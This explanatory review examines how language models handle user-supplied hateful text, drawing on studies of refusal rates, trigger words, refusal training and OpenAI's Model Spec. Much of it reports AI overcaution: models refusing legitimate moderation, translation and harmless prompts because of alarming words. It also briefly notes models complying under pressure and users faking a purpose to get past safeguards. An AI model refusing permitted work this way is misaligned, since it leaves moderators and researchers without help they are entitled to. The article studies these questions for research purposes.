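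Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the collection. Mixtral refused 32.5% of the texts in one collection but only 3.7% in another. The instruction was the same, so the difference must come from the texts. The collection with the most refusals mentions many more social groups, and Im and colleagues suspect that these mentions made models overestimate the harm.

To compare groups, they calculated

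R = share of refused texts that mention a group / share of all texts that mention it.

R was highest for nationality, at 1.63, which means that mentions of a nationality were 1.63 times as common in refused texts as in all texts. Religion followed at 1.49 and political ideology at 1.36, while race, sexual orientation and social class were between 1.16 and 1.30. Gender was lowest at 0.81. A service that used these models to clean up a forum would therefore fail more often on abuse about nationality or religion than on abuse about women. But the ratios don't account for toxicity. Refused texts were generally more toxic than average, so part of the difference could be because abuse about some groups was more extreme.

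Refusal rates also varied by language. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of Chinese ones. Im and colleagues think the low Chinese rate probably means models are less sensitive to hate in Chinese. If so, these models complied partly because they failed to detect the hate.

### Judging the task, the text and the output

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between judging whether an instruction is acceptable (task-level judgement) and judging whether the supplied text is (content-level judgement). They think a model should stop an otherwise harmless task when the supplied text is harmful, and they compare this to a professional code under which translators should refuse texts that could harm the public interest.

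In this study, from March 2026, they combined 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories with nine tasks and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. An automatic detector then judged whether each output was harmful. These are averages over all the models and categories, with three tasks in each row:

| Kind of task | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| Translating, polishing or summarising the text | 41.0% |
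| Extending it, explaining it or writing a story from it | 31.5% |
| Writing mostly new text on its topic, in its style or to spread it | 10.4% |

Translation had the highest rate of any task, at 51.2%. Chu and colleagues treat this as a failure, but a faithful translation of a harmful text will be harmful too, and the user already has the original. The tasks that asked for new posts are more worrying because the model adds something. One asked for posts about an invented ethnic group on the topic of the supplied text, which is close to a request for hate speech if that text is hateful. The models produced harmful output much less often in these tasks, so they seem to distinguish, at least roughly, between passing on harmful text and writing more of it.

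Models produced harmful output least often when the supplied text was hateful, on fewer than one of the nine tasks on average, compared with nearly five when it described graphic violence. GPT-5.2 produced harmful output in 35.5% of cases and the older GPT-4 Turbo in 21.7%. The newer model is therefore less safe by Chu and colleagues' standard, but the choice of standard matters, because a moderator who needs hateful posts translated might find the newer model more useful.

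The two studies conflict less than their definitions suggest. A polite rewrite of a racist post would break Chu and colleagues' rule that the model should stop, but their detector would count the output as harmless. It therefore helps to judge the output as well as the task and the input text. Detoxification removes hate, translation preserves it, and writing new hateful posts adds to it. A model that took this into account could help with detoxification, refuse to write new hateful posts, and decide about translation from the context.

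This requires a model to recognise harmful text, and models often can. In a further test with 94 hateful texts, Chu and colleagues told six older models to check the safety of each text before translating it. The share of harmful translations fell below 5% for five models and by 72 percentage points to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They conclude that the models can recognise harmful content but don't always use this ability. However, an instruction to check for safety also implies that refusing may be the right response, so the models may have already noticed the hate and only changed how they understood the task.

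### Why supplied text can trigger a refusal

A model receives the instruction and the supplied text as one sequence of words, and has to learn which part is the request. Safety training may give it little practice at this. Chu and colleagues read 500 examples from a large public collection used for such training and found none that resembled a translation of harmful text. If nearly every slur in the training examples comes with a refusal, a model can learn to refuse whenever a slur appears, regardless of the instruction.

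*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, November 2026) measured how much single words affect refusal in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, sampling ten answers to most prompts. Adding one unrelated harm word to prompts that the models had answered raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate test on harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused, replacing one word with a synonym that had no association with harm lowered the rate by 3 to 28 points, whereas replacing a less important word changed it by at most 2.

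Zhang and colleagues found the ten words with the strongest effect on refusal in one set of tests on Qwen3.5-4B and added them to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words of similar length. In 98.6% of these refusals, the model responded as if the user had asked about the added word. When the researchers asked in a new conversation, the model could often identify which word didn't belong, but the word still affected its refusals.

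Zhang and colleagues added either a harm word or a neutral word to the same prompt and measured the difference in activations. They averaged these differences over 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words to get a direction that harm words had in common. Adding this direction when prompts had no added word raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Subtracting it when prompts had an added harm word removed 41% to 92% of the extra refusals. This is causal evidence that many different words affect refusal partly through the same internal signal.

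The researchers then measured this signal for more than 71,000 words in Qwen3.5-4B. Slurs, sexual terms and words for violent crimes were among the strongest triggers. People who study or moderate hate speech have to quote such words, so they are more likely than most users to be wrongly refused. But trigger words can't explain every refusal. Im and colleagues found swear words in only about a fifth of the refused texts from the collection with the most refusals, although group names and slurs may have acted as triggers in other texts.

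Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B with 24 words that suggest a legitimate purpose, in six groups that included educational, fictional and professional terms. No group clearly lowered refusal, and words about containment raised it by 7.5 points. The test used single words, so it doesn't show that models ignore a full description of a project. It does suggest that a small model's refusals can depend more on an alarming word than on a reassuring one. Wording also affected refusal of harmful requests.

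### Teaching reasons instead of a stock refusal

Part of this oversensitivity may come from how developers write the refusals in their training examples. Many begin with a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," and then explain why. Kim and Kim, in *Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026), tested whether models would better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones if they learned only from the explanations.

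They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They kept the requests and most of the wording the same, but either left the refusals intact, removed the stock phrase or removed the explanation. They also made a version in which the explanation named what the user had asked for. For a request about counterfeiting, for example, the explanation was that counterfeiting money is illegal, rather than that "this kind of behaviour" is.

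The table shows results for two of the models, with figures from two test sets in each cell. The harmless requests, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon, resemble harmful ones.

| Training examples contained | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless requests answered | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B, harmless requests answered | Mistral-7B, harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
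| Stock phrase and reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% | 49% and 55% | 1% and 0% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% and 44% | 3% and 2% | 56% and 53% | 5% and 1% |
| Reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% | 75% and 77% | 4% and 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% | 83% and 85% | 6% and 8% |

Removing the stock phrase from the training examples made both models answer many more harmless requests, but also slightly more harmful ones on some tests. When trained only on reasons that named the request, Mistral answered 8% of the harmful requests in one set, compared with none when trained on both the phrase and the reason. Under deliberate pressure, models trained on reasons alone complied about as often as those trained on both.

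When Kim and Kim replaced the apology before every reason with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless requests in the two sets, almost as few as with the apology. With fifteen different refusal phrases instead of a single one, it answered 55% on both sets, which was still fewer than with no phrase. A fixed opening, whatever its wording, seems to let the model learn to give a standard response to an alarming word without learning what makes the request harmful.

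Another experiment tested this shortcut directly by adding the stock phrase only to training examples that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, compared with 88% to 90% when the phrase accompanied a different word or none.

Kim and Kim did not test hate speech. Their harmless requests only look harmful, whereas a moderator may ask a model to classify a post that really is hateful. Explanations might teach a model that mocking someone's religion is cruel without teaching it that translating the mockery for a court is acceptable. To teach that distinction, developers would probably have to include examples that pair the same hateful text with both acceptable and unacceptable instructions.

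### What OpenAI tells its models

Developers also have to decide which uses of hateful text to allow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, bars them from generating hateful content about protected groups, including slurs, insults and dehumanising language. OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies building products on its models can override it.

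OpenAI's rule on hateful content lets models refer to such content or depict it objectively for critical, analytical or educational purposes, provided they don't endorse it. In one example, a user asks for a line of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI accepts an answer that labels the quotation as propaganda and criticises it, but not one that gives the same quotation without criticism. This covers much of what a historian or teacher needs. It is less clear what a novelist can ask for, because the rule doesn't list artistic purposes, while the rule on erotica and gore does.

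A user's request can make insults acceptable if they don't target protected groups, but not hate speech. For example, if a short, balding professor asks for jokes at his own expense, the model should write them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's rules allow a model to translate hate speech. OpenAI lets its models translate, summarise or classify sensitive text that a user supplies, even if they would not be allowed to write it from scratch. The company reasons that this adds little risk because the user already has the text, and it mentions moderation as a legitimate use. But the exception applies only to what OpenAI calls restricted and sensitive content. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists dangerous information and personal data as restricted, erotica and gore as sensitive, and hateful content under a separate rule. Read literally, the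 exception may not cover a faithful translation of hate speech, although the allowance for analysis and education might.

OpenAI's rules treat good and bad purposes differently. They allow no exception for a good cause when the content is restricted or sensitive, so a model should not write new disallowed material even for apparently legitimate research. But a bad purpose can make an acceptable request unacceptable. For example, a model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a curious user, but should refuse if the user wants to build one. This difference makes sense because people have a reason to invent a good purpose but hardly ever a bad one.

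OpenAI replaced these rules on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a version organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how models should use context to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar overall in philosophy and practice.

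### Should a stated purpose unlock new hateful text?

The best argument for purpose-bound generation, which means letting a model write hateful text for approved uses only, is that some useful work can't be done without it. Shen and colleagues needed thousands of GPT-4's responses to discover that detectors misjudged its writing. Chu and colleagues used an uncensored model to write the harmful texts for their experiments. Well-equipped researchers and determined racists can both use that model, so a strict ban in commercial chatbots mostly affects people who have only an ordinary chatbot, including novelists and the volunteers who moderate small forums.

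Nobody can get around a flat ban by lying about their purpose. A ban is also easier to test, because any new hate speech counts as a failure regardless of what the user said. A developer that allows exceptions has to check that the model doesn't extend them to similar requests, since Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained to behave badly in one context could do so again in contexts that resembled it. A tirade written for a villain is also just as effective for harassment once someone copies it out of the story.

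A stated purpose is also weak evidence of intent, and it gets weaker once people know that it works. Suppose 10% of people who ask for hateful text intend to harass someone, and 80% of the others mention a legitimate purpose. If only 20% of the harassers mention one, they make up 2 / (2 + 72), or about 3%, of the people who mention a purpose. But if the model always accepts such claims, harassers will learn to make them. If 95% of them do, their share rises to 9.5 / (9.5 + 72), or about 12%. That is slightly worse than if the model ignored the claims, since harassers are only 10% of everyone who asks.

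Evidence is more useful when it is hard to fake. A developer could limit the generation of test data to organisations whose identity and work it has checked, and keep records of what they produce. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) already warn that people who get around its safeguards may lose access, which would hurt a verified company much more than someone who can open another free account. This would suit detector testing, where a fairly small number of organisations need a lot of hateful text. The model would still have to refuse to write such text for everyone else, and Africa and Holmes's invented token, which might have served as a switch for trusted users, did not work for harassment.

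Most novelists have no organisation to vouch for them. The model could instead consider the manuscript, and write a bigoted character's lines only for a scene the user has already developed. Producing a few chapters is harder than claiming to be writing a novel, but anyone can paste them from a published book.
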